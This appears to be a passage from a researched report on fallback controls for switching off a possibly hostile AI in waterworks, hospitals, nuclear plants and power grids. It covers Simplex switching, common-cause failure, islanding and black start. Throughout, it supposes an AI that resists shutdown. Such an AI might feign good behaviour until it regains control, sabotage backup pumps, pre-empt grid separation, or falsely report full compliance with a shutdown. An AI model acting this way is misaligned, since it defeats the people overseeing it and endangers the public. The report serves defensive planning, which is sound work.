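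Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security company Tenable, told E&E News that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence was "a step backward", and that companies could use better patches and secure coding. This is a reasonable objection when the aim is to keep attackers out. It has less force when the operator is switching off an AI controller, because even a perfectly patched plant still needs something to run it afterwards.

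People have never been able to run some functions by hand because they are physically too slow. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives two examples from electricity: balancing the load on a smart grid within milliseconds, and stopping one electrical failure from setting off others. People are also too slow to cut off a short circuit before it damages equipment, or to control the electronics that connect batteries and solar farms to the grid, which can switch thousands of times a second. Sharma and Pursiainen would let machines handle such tasks within fixed safety limits but require human approval for restoring service afterwards. The Ukrainian case fits this division well, since crews were able to end a blackout that the operators could not stop.

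For a similar reason, people can't screen card payments for fraud by hand. If a bank handled ten million payments a day and a person spent one minute on each, the bank would need about 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A very large bank might be able to hire them, but each decision would still take at least thirty times as long as the two seconds available.

Where people are too slow to take over from an AI, the fallback has to be another machine, but that machine doesn't necessarily need AI. For example, simpler automatic equipment has long protected power lines from short circuits.

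### Is reduced output enough?

Manual operation rarely matches normal output, but its supporters say it doesn't have to. Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents US utilities, suggested that operators might run the grid by hand in a degraded state "simply to keep the power running". Partial output can still be very useful because the first part of a service is usually worth the most. People need water to drink before they need it to wash cars, and a grid operator can supply hospitals before shops. If somebody can direct the remaining output to the most important uses, a fallback that restores 80% of output may prevent much more than 80% of the harm.

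Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, shows how well manual operation can work. On 19 March 2019, ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, hit its whole global organisation. Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack* (2019) reported that two days later, four of its five business areas were running at or near normal, some with extra manual work. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, was at about half capacity. AlCircle's *Hydro's Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity* reported that a week after the attack, three of that division's four units had recovered to 70–80%, while the fourth, Building Systems, was almost at a standstill.

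The difference probably came from how much information each job needed. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, but a supplier of building parts has to know what each customer ordered, and those records were on the computers.

Norsk Hydro estimated that the first full week cost it 300–350 million Norwegian kroner, or about $40 million, mostly from lost sales and margins in Extruded Solutions. By the end of June its estimate of the total had reached 550–650 million kroner, so normal production speeds did not mean that the losses had ended. Still, customers could wait for aluminium, and the company could count its losses in money. The case shows what people can do when the machinery still works and only the computers around it are unavailable. It provides little evidence about an AI determined to stay in control, because the attackers were criminals looking for a payment.

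Patients cannot wait in the same way. *Hacked to Pieces*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, examined 74 ransomware attacks that hit 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It used claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients fell by 17–25%, depending on the type of care, and revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%. Patient numbers recovered within about three weeks.

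Staffing barely changed compared with other hospitals, so the problem was that the same people could do less on paper. SecureWorld (2024) describes some of the reasons. Without electronic records, staff may not know a patient's medicines or allergies. Somebody has to carry laboratory results by hand, and nurses cannot monitor patients from a distance, so they may miss a sudden decline.

Some patients appear to have died because of ransomware attacks on hospitals. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, the share who died there rose by 0.77 percentage points compared with patients at other hospitals in the same state, though this narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Compared with hospitals attacked later, the rise was 1.2 points. These estimates suggest 8 to 12 extra deaths in hospital for every 1,000 such patients. In the most severe attacks, which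 delayed scheduled care or sent ambulances elsewhere, the rise was 1.28 to 1.87 points. In the version published in 2026, the overall increase is 34–38% of the normal rate, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

These figures warrant caution because McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the patients who died might have died within weeks anyway, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference at 30 days. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in hospital remained very unlikely even during an attack.

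Ransomware also disables many systems besides AI. A hospital that lost only its software for flagging suspicious scans would keep its records, laboratory links and scanners, so the harm should be much smaller. The study is better evidence of what could happen if hospitals came to run those systems through AI and then had to switch it off.

The hospital evidence weakens the argument for accepting reduced output. Nearby hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, so total emergency care in the region hardly fell, and McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at those hospitals. But patients already in the affected wards were more likely to die. A fallback that keeps 80% of a service going can therefore look adequate in the totals even when the people who lose the other 20% have no substitute.

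The neighbouring hospitals could help only because they still had their own computers. If every hospital in a region relied on the same AI and lost it on the same day, there would be nowhere to send the ambulances. Switching the AI off at one hospital at a time would preserve that help, unless it was too dangerous to leave running at the others.

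## How can a simple non-AI controller take over from an AI?

When people are too slow to take over from an AI, a conventional controller can often do it. It follows fixed rules that an engineer could write on a single page. At a waterworks, it might start a pump when a tank is nearly full and stop it once the water level has fallen. It would probably use more electricity than an AI that schedules pumping for the cheapest hours, but the tank would not overflow.

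A simple controller can take over from an AI only if it gets control in time. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had a backup wheel in the cockpit, but by the time they tried it, the automation had put the aircraft into a state where they could not turn the wheel. A backup controller that takes over when the water is a centimetre from the brim has the same problem. Engineers therefore add a monitor that takes control from the AI while the backup can still cope.

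### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* described the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, which could be an AI, normally runs the process. A simple controller stands ready, and a decision module switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) explained that the combined system has the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

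Sorting a list is a small example of the idea. Suppose a fast new sorting program contains undiscovered errors. A short program can check whether each list it returns is complete and in order. If a list fails the check, an old, slow program sorts the original list instead, so the user always gets a correct result. Errors in physical processes can't always be undone, such as when a water tank overflows, so the decision module has to act before anything goes wrong.

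Airliners already use a version of this. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex flight controller and a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

This approach suits AI because engineers have to prove only that the simple controller and the decision module work. They could not prove by testing that the AI works. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), testing alone can rule out hidden design faults only if it covers every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A controller with ten on/off inputs has 1,024 combinations, which a computer can test almost instantly. With 40 inputs there are about a trillion, which would take 35 years at a thousand tests a second, even without testing different sequences.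 An AI that reads hundreds of sensors has far too many combinations to test.

Engineers now use the broader term runtime assurance for methods that check a controller while it is running, and ASTM International has published a standard practice for using them in aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought about the backup. One puts a heavy burden of proof on the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, while the other does not assume that the backup is safe. The first approach makes more sense for a service that may have to run without its AI for weeks, because nothing would catch the backup's mistakes.

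### Working out when to switch

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint, and recoverable if the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. A tank filled to just below the brim is admissible because it has not overflowed, but it may not be recoverable if the water is rising.

Suppose a tank overflows at 5.0 metres, the water can rise by up to 0.2 metres a minute, and the backup pump takes three minutes to act. The level could rise 0.6 metres in that time, so

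switching level = 5.0 − (0.2 × 3) = 4.4 metres

The decision module must switch at or below 4.4 metres, assuming that the pump, once working, removes water at least as fast as it flows in. This limit leaves no room for error, because the water could reach the brim just as the pump starts working. If the monitor reads the level only once a minute, the water could rise another 0.2 metres between readings, which lowers the limit to 4.2 metres. If the gauge can also be wrong by 0.1 metres, the limit falls to 4.1 metres.

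A monitor that checks the AI's next action before it is carried out can allow the AI more freedom. If the level is 4.3 metres and the AI tries to open the inlet fully for the next minute, the water would reach 4.5 metres, which is beyond recovery, so the monitor switches to the backup. If the AI tries to close the inlet, the AI keeps control. The waterworks would also need a lower limit, calculated in the same way, to stop the tank running dry.

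The calculation has to use the fastest rise the equipment makes possible, which may be faster than any staff have seen. Suppose the AI can also open a second inlet that nobody normally uses, and the water then rises at 0.4 metres a minute. From 4.4 metres, the tank would overflow in 1.5 minutes, but the pump needs three. The safe switching level would therefore be 3.8 metres.

The monitor also protects only what it measures. An AI could hold the water at a safe three metres while starting and stopping the pump every few seconds until the motor burned out, leaving the backup without a working pump. The waterworks could prevent this by reserving one pump that the AI cannot command.

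If the limits are right, staff can disconnect the AI at any moment. This is a considerable advantage over manual operation, which works best after preparations that a hostile AI might notice.

The designers must also decide when the AI gets control back. If the backup lowered the tank to 4.39 metres and immediately returned control, the AI might raise the level again, and the two could swap control every few minutes. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module waits until the system has stabilised under the backup, using a minimum average time between switches. The waterworks might require the level to stay below 3.5 metres for 20 minutes before returning control to the AI.

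Returning control to the AI automatically makes sense if it has made a passing mistake. But if staff switched the AI off because they thought it was dangerous, a person should have to restore the connection, preferably with a physical key or by plugging in a cable, because a hostile AI could behave well until it got control back.

A tank is an easy case because it has only one quantity to watch. In an aircraft or a power grid, many quantities affect one another, and engineers have to work out which combinations the backup can recover from. If they are too cautious, the AI loses control more often than necessary, and if they are too generous, the backup takes over too late. Working out these combinations is still an active research problem, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies it as the main constraint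 on designing a safe switching rule. Some designs use formulas worked out in advance. Others check the AI's commands as they arrive, and use a stored set of safe commands if the check takes too long.

Detecting that the AI has stopped responding altogether requires no such analysis. A watchdog timer, which expects a regular signal from the AI, can hand control to the backup when none arrives. It would have caught the outages that hit several AI services in 2026, but it cannot detect bad commands from an AI that keeps responding.

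### Shutdown systems in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries have long kept their safety shutdown systems separate from the controls that run the process. A shutdown system typically has its own sensors, logic and valves. If the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit, the shutdown system cuts off the feed, whatever the main controller is doing. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum's *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* presents this separation as a way to keep software manageable.

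A system like this would reduce retaliatory damage (R) by limiting what a hostile AI could do with the equipment, though attackers have targeted shutdown systems too. It does little to reduce withdrawal loss (W), because it protects people by stopping the process. A refinery can stop for a day and sell less fuel, but if a waterworks stops, the town has no water. A waterworks therefore needs a controller that can keep the pumps running as well as one that can halt them.

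### Backup systems in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant also needs more than a way to stop, because its fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. US federal regulations, published in the eCFR, therefore require every pressurised water reactor to have a second way to start some of its protective equipment. If the normal shutdown system fails when the plant needs it, this backup must automatically start the emergency water supply and stop the turbine. The backup must work differently from the normal system and be independent of it from the sensor's output to the final device.

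For digital systems more generally, the requirement is narrower than it used to be. In 2022, NRC staff asked for permission to use risk analysis to decide how much diversity a plant needs, which could include having no diverse automatic backup (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The commissioners approved the request with edits in May 2023. Under the resulting policy (Veil, 2023, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*), applicants must show that they have dealt with common-cause failures, and must provide a diverse backup if a failure would pose a significant risk and they cannot show that other measures are adequate. The backup can be manual if people can act in time.

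The revised policy also calls for the main control room to have displays and manual controls independent of the digital system, so that staff can start critical safety functions themselves. Applicants may propose an alternative if it keeps the plant comparably safe.

The rules may loosen further. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed explicitly requiring safety systems to address common-cause failures, while letting applicants choose how. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 30 October 2026 as the date for the final version. A broader proposal in July 2026 would let applicants justify departures from the NRC's general design criteria without a separate exemption, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. One of those criteria calls for diversity in protection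 systems as far as practical.

Nuclear regulators have worried about common-cause failure since at least 1969, and they are relaxing the rules after decades of experience with how reactors fail. Nobody has comparable experience with AI in control rooms, which is a reason for operators of AI to copy the older, stricter approach, at least until they can estimate the risks as well as nuclear engineers can.

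### Why a backup can fail with the main system

Suppose a plant has two control channels, and each fails once in every 1,000 occasions when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together about once in a million occasions:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The chance of a shared failure is

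5% × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

The backup is then about 50 times less useful than the first calculation suggested. Adding a third channel with the same shared weakness would barely help, because whatever disables the first two would disable the third too. Reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 1% would help much more, cutting the chance of a joint failure to about one in 90,000.

The 5% is only an illustration. Liu and Ma (2026), in a report for the NRC, say that the risk of common-cause failure and the reliability of digital components remain difficult to assess. The calculation also covers only accidental failures. If a hostile AI could reach both channels, it might deliberately disable both at once, and one in 20,000 would be far too optimistic.

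Having different teams write the software for two channels does not guarantee that the channels will fail independently. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions rarely failed, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

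The experiment used students and a single program, so we can't use it to estimate how often other pairs of systems would fail together. It does show that we cannot simply multiply two systems' failure rates to get the chance that both fail, though using different software may still help. In his article, Sha also questioned the common belief that diverse software is robust, and he proposed making one of the two controllers simple enough to get right.

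Even a perfect backup can fail if it depends on something the AI also uses. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all the parts of the design run on one computer and its operating system crashes, the backup crashes too. Other shared equipment in a plant can cause the same problem.

| Shared part | How it can disable both controllers | How to separate them |
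|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A stuck gauge hides a rising tank from both | Give the backup its own gauge, of a different type |
| Power | One failed supply turns both off | Give the backup its own supply |
| Networks | A flood of traffic blocks both sets of commands | Wire the backup directly to the pump |
| Login services | Staff can't sign in to either | Use a local password or physical key |
| Maintenance | The same technician or laptop introduces the same error in both | Use different people and tools |

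The FAA's ground stop in November 2026 was partly a network problem of this kind, because the faulty router installation flooded the backup line with traffic. In its guidance, the NRC similarly warns reviewers about shared power supplies, communications and maintenance tools, and recommends connecting manual controls downstream of any equipment that the fault could affect. At a waterworks, this means wiring the start button to the pump's motor, bypassing the controller that the AI commands. When the two controllers share a device, the safety commands should take priority.

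A backup can also fail by acting at the wrong time or only partly. The NRC's guidance gives the example of an emergency cooling system that does not fully start while the display shows that it has. Staff may take longer to find and correct this than a complete failure. The same could be true if an AI obeyed half of a shutdown command and reported that it had obeyed all of it. This is a good reason for the backup to have its own gauges.

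### Which backup is best?

An operator could replace an AI with conventional automation, an earlier version of the same AI, or an AI from another supplier. Conventional automation is usually the best choice for controlling equipment because engineers can test it thoroughly and it has little in common with the AI. It will probably be less efficient and handle fewer situations. At the waterworks, this might mean a larger electricity bill, which would add much less to W than losing the water supply would.

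An earlier version of the AI is easier to substitute, since staff already know how to use it and it connects to the same software. Developers switched to earlier versions when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and lost only some quality and time. But the two versions probably share training data, a supplier and a login service. If staff switched off the newer version because it had begun to deceive them, they would have little reason to trust its predecessor. The Boeing 777's secondary controller avoids this problem because it draws on an older, conventional design with its own long record.

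A backup AI from another supplier would protect an operator if one supplier went bankrupt or became the target of a government order. It offers less protection against technical faults, because the two AIs may make similar mistakes or fail at the same time, as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did in September 2026. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in components that learn from data. It recommends backups that use different kinds of algorithm or sensor. Knight and Leveson's result supports this, although they tested programs written by students rather than AIs. Two AIs trained on much of the same text could have more in common than two students do.

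A simple controller cannot take over everything an AI does. If an electricity company's engineers use a language model to search thousands of manuals, for example, the best substitute may be a model from a second supplier. Without one, the engineers would have to search the manuals themselves.

### Advice from nine security agencies

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual operation. It also advises them to set thresholds for reverting, for example when the AI's output falls below a required standard of safety or performance, and to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and emergency procedures.

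Several other recommendations would make the AI easier to remove. CISA and its partners advise operators to check first whether existing technology meets their needs, to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep a list of AI components and anything that relies on them. Where possible, the plant should send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in. The agencies also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, summarised the advice on adoption as using AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

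The agencies warn about AI built into other equipment. Some local controllers now include small predictive models, including models that help keep equipment in a safe state, and some devices need an internet connection for their AI features to work. An operator could therefore buy what looks like a conventional backup and find that it contains AI too. The agencies recommend that operators ask suppliers where they have used AI and write contracts that let the operator turn it off.

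The agencies' advice is voluntary. They wrote it with AI malfunctions and attacks on AI in mind, and it does not cover an AI that resists being switched off. They set no limit on how long the changeover may take and no minimum level of service afterwards. They suggest using alternative sensors to check the AI's output, but they do not ask operators to show that the fallback is independent of the AI. A waterworks could follow the advice on reverting to conventional control by installing a simple controller that uses the same gauge, network and login service as its AI, and a failure in one of these could then disable both.

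## Can parts of a power grid run on their own?

A waterworks needs electricity for its pumps, whether an AI, a simple controller or a worker runs them. Most other essential services also fail soon after the grid does. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 disrupted trains, traffic signals and telecommunications. Internet traffic to Cloudflare, which delivers many websites, fell to about 80% below the previous week's level in Spain and 90% below it in Portugal, according to the Internet Society.

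An AI that controlled a whole national grid could therefore put all these services at risk at once, including those that had never used AI. Withdrawal loss (W) would be very large if nobody could balance the grid without the AI. Retaliatory damage (R) could be just as large if the AI could open circuit breakers across the country. Islanding can limit both by running part of the grid separately from the rest, with local generation matching local demand. A region that can do this could keep its hospitals and pumps running while engineers removed the AI from the national control room.

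### How an island separates from the grid

Engineers have to choose an island's boundary in advance. A good boundary encloses enough generation to meet at least the most important demand inside it. It also crosses few power lines, because each line it crosses needs a breaker to disconnect it. A city that imports nearly all its electricity makes a poor island, even if it has many hospitals.

To separate the island, staff or automatic devices open the breakers on every line that crosses the boundary. Generation inside must then match demand almost immediately. Generators reduce their output if there is too much power, and those with spare capacity increase it if there is too little. If supply still falls short, automatic devices disconnect some customers, which is called load shedding. Planners decide beforehand who loses power first, so that hospitals keep it longest.

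Disconnecting a street with rooftop solar panels on a sunny day removes its generation as well as its demand, which can make a power shortage worse. After the 2025 blackout, a European expert panel recommended that load-shedding schemes avoid cutting off areas that are sending power into the grid, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

The island then has to hold its frequency and voltage steady. Balancing generation and demand keeps the frequency steady, but the voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power and raise the voltage, while some generators, and devices called shunt reactors, absorb it and lower the voltage. An island with enough generation can still collapse if its voltage is too high or too low.

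When the main grid is safe again, staff reconnect the island. They first match its frequency and voltage to the grid's, then close a breaker when the two alternating currents are in step. If the island runs at 50.1 hertz and the grid at 50, this happens once every ten seconds. Closing the breaker at the wrong time can damage generators. If the island separated to escape a dangerous AI, staff also need to be sure that the AI no longer controls anything on the main grid.

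### Why the first response has to be automatic

When an island loses its imports, the energy stored in its spinning generators covers the shortfall for a moment. The generators slow down as they give up this energy, and the frequency falls with them. At first, it falls at this rate:

rate of fall = (nominal frequency × lost power) ÷ (2 × inertia constant × system capacity)

The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the generators' full output. Suppose an island has generators with a total capacity of 1,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA), the unit engineers use for generator ratings. Its inertia constant is 4 seconds, it normally runs at 50 hertz, and it loses 200 megawatts (MW) of imports. The rate of fall is

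(50 × 200) ÷ (2 × 4 × 1,000) = 1.25 hertz a second

With a 200 MW shortfall, the frequency would drop by 1 hertz in 0.8 seconds. The spinning parts hold 4,000 megajoules, and slowing them by 1 hertz, or 2%, releases about 4% of that energy, because the energy depends on the square of the speed. The shortfall uses up those 160 megajoules in 0.8 seconds. With half the inertia, the same drop would take 0.4 seconds.

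The frequency of a real grid can fall about this fast. During the 2025 blackout, Spain's grid frequency fell from 48.20 to 48.00 hertz in 0.22 seconds, or about 0.9 hertz a second, according to the timeline in the Spanish government's official inquiry report, *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*. Those two frequencies are the last of the six thresholds at which Spain's automatic equipment disconnects customers.

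No operator could respond in time, but a conventional relay can. It measures the frequency and opens a breaker when the frequency drops below a fixed limit. If the limit is 49 hertz and the breaker takes 0.15 seconds to open, the frequency in the example falls to about 48.8 hertz by then, or 48.6 with half the inertia. An island with little inertia may therefore need a higher limit, or may have to disconnect more customers in the first step.

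Frequency can fall much more slowly in a planned separation. If staff start local generators and reduce imports from 200 MW to 20 MW before opening the breakers, the frequency takes eight seconds to fall by 1 hertz, even if nothing else responds. A hostile AI that noticed these preparations could raise imports just before the breakers opened. Engineers should therefore plan load shedding for the largest import the lines can carry, even if the island normally imports far less.

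### Restarting a dead grid

If the island collapses anyway, staff have to restart it without electricity from outside, which is called a black start. Most large power stations can't do this alone, because their pumps, fans and control systems need electricity before the station produces any. A hydroelectric station needs very little, so a battery or small diesel generator can often start it. Staff then send power from the first station to a second along a route called a crank path, and use both to start a third.

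Reconnecting customers is slow because each new block of demand pulls the frequency down. Endesa, one of Spain's largest electricity companies, reports in *Zero power on the grid. Now what?* that the country's distribution companies could at first add only 25 or 50 MW at a time. By the formula above, adding 50 MW to an island of 500 MVA with an inertia constant of 4 seconds makes the frequency fall at more than 0.6 hertz a second. Once the island has grown to 5,000 MVA, the same block has a tenth of the effect, so staff can add customers faster. They also have to guess how much each block will use, because fridges and heaters that have been off for hours all start at once.

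### The Iberian blackout

The 2025 blackout involved both islanding and black start on a large scale. It began when rising voltage caused generators in southern Spain to disconnect. Those generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and led to more disconnections. Spanish operators switched shunt reactors by hand. When the voltage began its final rise at 12:32pm, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation from the association of European grid operators.

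At 12:33:21, protective devices automatically cut the alternating-current lines between Spain and France. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, this separation kept the blackout from spreading across Europe. But it also left Spain and Portugal as an unprepared island, and their grid collapsed completely three seconds later. Load shedding worked as designed, but it corrects a shortage of generation and could not lower the voltage. Power Magazine reports that in the expert panel's simulations, additional inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of Europe. An island designed only for a fall in frequency could fail in the same way.

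Spain recovered quickly because its neighbours still had power. Electricity arrived from France at 12:44pm, 11 minutes after the collapse, and from Morocco at 1:04pm, according to ENTSO-E (2025). Staff built three main islands around these connections, in Catalonia, the Basque Country and the south, and smaller ones around hydroelectric stations. They added gas-fired stations and customers as each island became stable, then joined the main islands between about 5:30pm and 8pm. Staff had restored about half of Spain's demand some ten or eleven hours after the collapse. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that it had restored 99.95% by 7am the next day.

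The power stations that were supposed to start without outside power (black start) did much worse. The Spanish government's inquiry received consistent reports that several stations required to provide black start could not sustain it, and joined the grid only when power arrived from another island. Attempts failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other areas. Portugal at first depended on two black-start stations of its own, according to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025). After earlier attempts had failed, they started at 4:11pm and 5:26pm, about four and five hours after the collapse. A connection from Spain at 6:36pm then sped up the recovery.

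Other problems would matter to anyone separating a grid from an AI. Distribution companies could not operate some substations remotely even after power returned, so crews had to drive there. Voice links failed at some distributors and generators, and solar and wind output that nobody could control destabilized some of the islands. The expert panel recommended realistic tests of black start and island operation every three years, and at least 24 hours of backup communications that do not depend on public networks.

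The blackout is good evidence that staff can rebuild a national grid from islands in less than a day when the neighbouring grids are healthy. But it was an accident, and the Spanish inquiry found no sign of a cyberattack, so nobody was trying to stop the recovery. If the same AI also ran the French and Moroccan grids and every country had to switch it off together, Spain could not count on getting power from France within 11 minutes, as it did in the blackout. Portugal's four-hour wait for its first station to start would be a better guide, though even four hours might be optimistic.

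### Restarting a grid under attack

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has tested black start against people who were trying to prevent it. Its RADICS programme developed tools for restoring a grid during a cyberattack and tested them in seven exercises between 2017 and 2020, according to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021). The programme aimed to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*.

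DARPA built small working substations on Plum Island, a federal research site off Long Island, New York, and connected them in a crank path. Volunteers from electricity companies had to get power to a "critical asset" on the island while a skilled team of attackers interfered. In the November 2018 exercise, part of the island ran on a separate grid (Defense One, 2018). The participants restarted it substation by substation and had to synchronise the systems of two mock utilities (CyberScoop). On the final day, an attack tripped the breakers at all seven low-voltage substations, and the operators had to start again (Newman, *Wired*, 2018).

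The attackers could also make the grid report false information. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, gave the example of a substation that appears to have power when it doesn't, so nobody tries to restore it. The researchers therefore looked for ways to check equipment without relying on its own reports. One team built a sensor that detects unusual software in a controller from its radio emissions. The sensor itself uses machine learning, so a company using it after switching off an AI would have to make sure it didn't depend on the AI's supplier or network.

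By the last exercise, in October 2020, the test grid had grown to three utilities, and staff from electricity companies and the National Guard were operating the tools themselves. DARPA concluded that the tools could catch threats on a grid, but that a serious weakness remained. Utilities that lose their control software can spend weeks modeling tens of thousands of points on the grid before they can restore it safely. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a prototype that builds such models in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. An operator planning to switch off an AI could prepare a model in advance and keep it on a computer the AI cannot reach.

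The RADICS exercises come closer to the case of an AI resisting shutdown than the Iberian blackout does, because the attackers kept adapting and interfering. But the exercises used a small grid with safeguards to protect the equipment, so participants never had to cope with burnt-out transformers. DARPA was also judging its own programme, and its announcement gives no restoration times or success rates. According to T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery*, no group of utilities has had to restart together after a cyberattack without phones or the internet. The US Energy Department now runs the exercises as training for utilities under the name Liberty Eclipse, with support from Idaho National Laboratory.

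### Solar, wind and batteries

Solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. These sources have no heavy generator spinning in step with the grid, so a grid that relies on them tends to have less inertia. Most of the inverters are grid-following, which means they measure the grid's alternating current and add power in time with it. When the grid loses power they have nothing to follow, so ordinary rooftop panels usually shut down in a blackout, even on a sunny day.

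A grid-forming inverter sets the voltage and frequency itself, so other equipment can follow it. Wind and solar farms could do this and help with black start if their owners designed them for it, and they need almost no power to start, according to CleanTechnica's *From Darkness to Light* (2025). But they need wind or sun, so a battery is more dependable for starting an island if it has some charge left.

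Batteries can also make up for low inertia by responding quickly. In the earlier example with half the inertia, the frequency fell at 2.5 hertz a second. If a battery began to supply the missing 200 MW after a tenth of a second, the fall would stop after about 0.25 hertz, before any relay had to disconnect customers. A battery that stored 200 megawatt-hours could supply that power for an hour, which would give slower generators time to start.

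During a short circuit in an island, inverters can supply only a little more current than normal, so protective devices designed for spinning generators may not detect the fault. Inverters also depend on software, so a hostile AI that could change the settings of thousands of them might disturb the frequency or prevent a black start. The fast controls inside each inverter should therefore follow fixed rules that the AI can't change, even if it normally decides when to charge and discharge the batteries.

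### What an island can keep running

A microgrid is a small local grid that can separate from the main one and run by itself. In October 2019, the Californian utility PG&E cut power to a large area to reduce the risk of wildfires. The outage lasted about a day for the Blue Lake Rancheria, a Native American tribe in northern California, which kept its own microgrid running on solar panels, a battery and a backup generator. Its filling station stayed open, and its hotel took in people who depended on medical equipment. This was a fairly easy test, because PG&E had planned the outage and nobody was attacking the microgrid.

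How long an island lasts depends mainly on its source of energy and how much its customers use.

| Source | What runs out | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Stored charge | Hours |
| Diesel generator | Fuel on site | A day to several days without deliveries |
| Gas-fired generator | Pressure in the pipeline | Days or longer, if the gas network still works |
| Solar panels and battery | Charge at night or in bad weather | Indefinitely for small loads, with interruptions |
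| Hydroelectric station | Water in the reservoir | Often weeks or longer |

Cutting demand can extend these times considerably. In a town that uses 10 MW, a 40 MWh battery would last four hours. If the town limited itself to 2 MW for its hospital, water pumps, emergency services and mobile phone masts, the battery would last 20 hours, and a modest solar farm might keep these services running for much longer. Electric heating, railways and heavy industry usually need far more power than a small island can spare.

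Some services need more than local electricity. A shop with power still can't take card payments normally if the bank's computers are in another region that has lost power. A waterworks may run out of treatment chemicals, and a hospital needs deliveries of medicines and food. An island can reduce W a great deal in the first days after a shutdown, but these outside needs matter more if the outage lasts for weeks.

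### Data centres with their own power

Data centres can form islands too. They commonly have batteries for the first minutes of a power cut and diesel generators for afterwards, and some developers build gas-fired power stations on site. This equipment could keep a dangerous AI running after the grid goes down. The kind of grid shutdown that Gruetzemacher and Barnett and colleagues consider would then black out homes and hospitals before it stopped the AI.

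The authorities could wait for the fuel to run out. At roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, a data centre that uses 100 MW would burn about 650,000 litres of diesel a day, or nearly 20 large tanker loads. Stopping the deliveries would probably shut it down within days, though an AI could do a great deal of harm in that time. A data centre with its own gas-fired power station could run until somebody closed the pipeline.

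Data centres can also disturb the grid by disconnecting from it. If a group of them switched 1,000 MW of demand to their own generators at the same moment, a grid with a capacity of 20,000 MVA and an inertia constant of 4 seconds would have too much generation. Its frequency would start to rise at about 0.3 hertz a second, by the same formula as before. An AI that controlled the data centres' power systems could do this on purpose, so those controls should have the same protection as a power station's.

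Cutting the power inside the data centre would be far better. Staff could open breakers between the servers and every source of electricity, including the batteries and generators, while the surrounding town kept its supply. They would need to be able to do this by hand, because the AI might control the building's power management software. A 100 MW station built for the AI could then supply the local hospital and water pumps, if engineers had installed the right connections and controls beforehand.

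## How does dividing up AI deployments limit what one system can threaten?

A grid island can keep a region's power on only if nothing outside the region can shut it off. If one AI ran every island in a country, it could threaten all of them at once, however carefully engineers had chosen the boundaries. Operators can limit this threat by dividing an AI deployment into compartments that cannot command or bring down one another. Switching off one compartment then mainly puts at risk the services that compartment runs.

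### Four ways to divide a deployment

Suppose a water company serves five cities and uses AI in all of them. It could divide the deployment by network, so that the AI that answers customers' emails has no connection to the pumps. It could divide by region, giving each city its own deployment with its own servers and passwords. It could also divide by supplier, using one company's model in three cities and another's in the other two.

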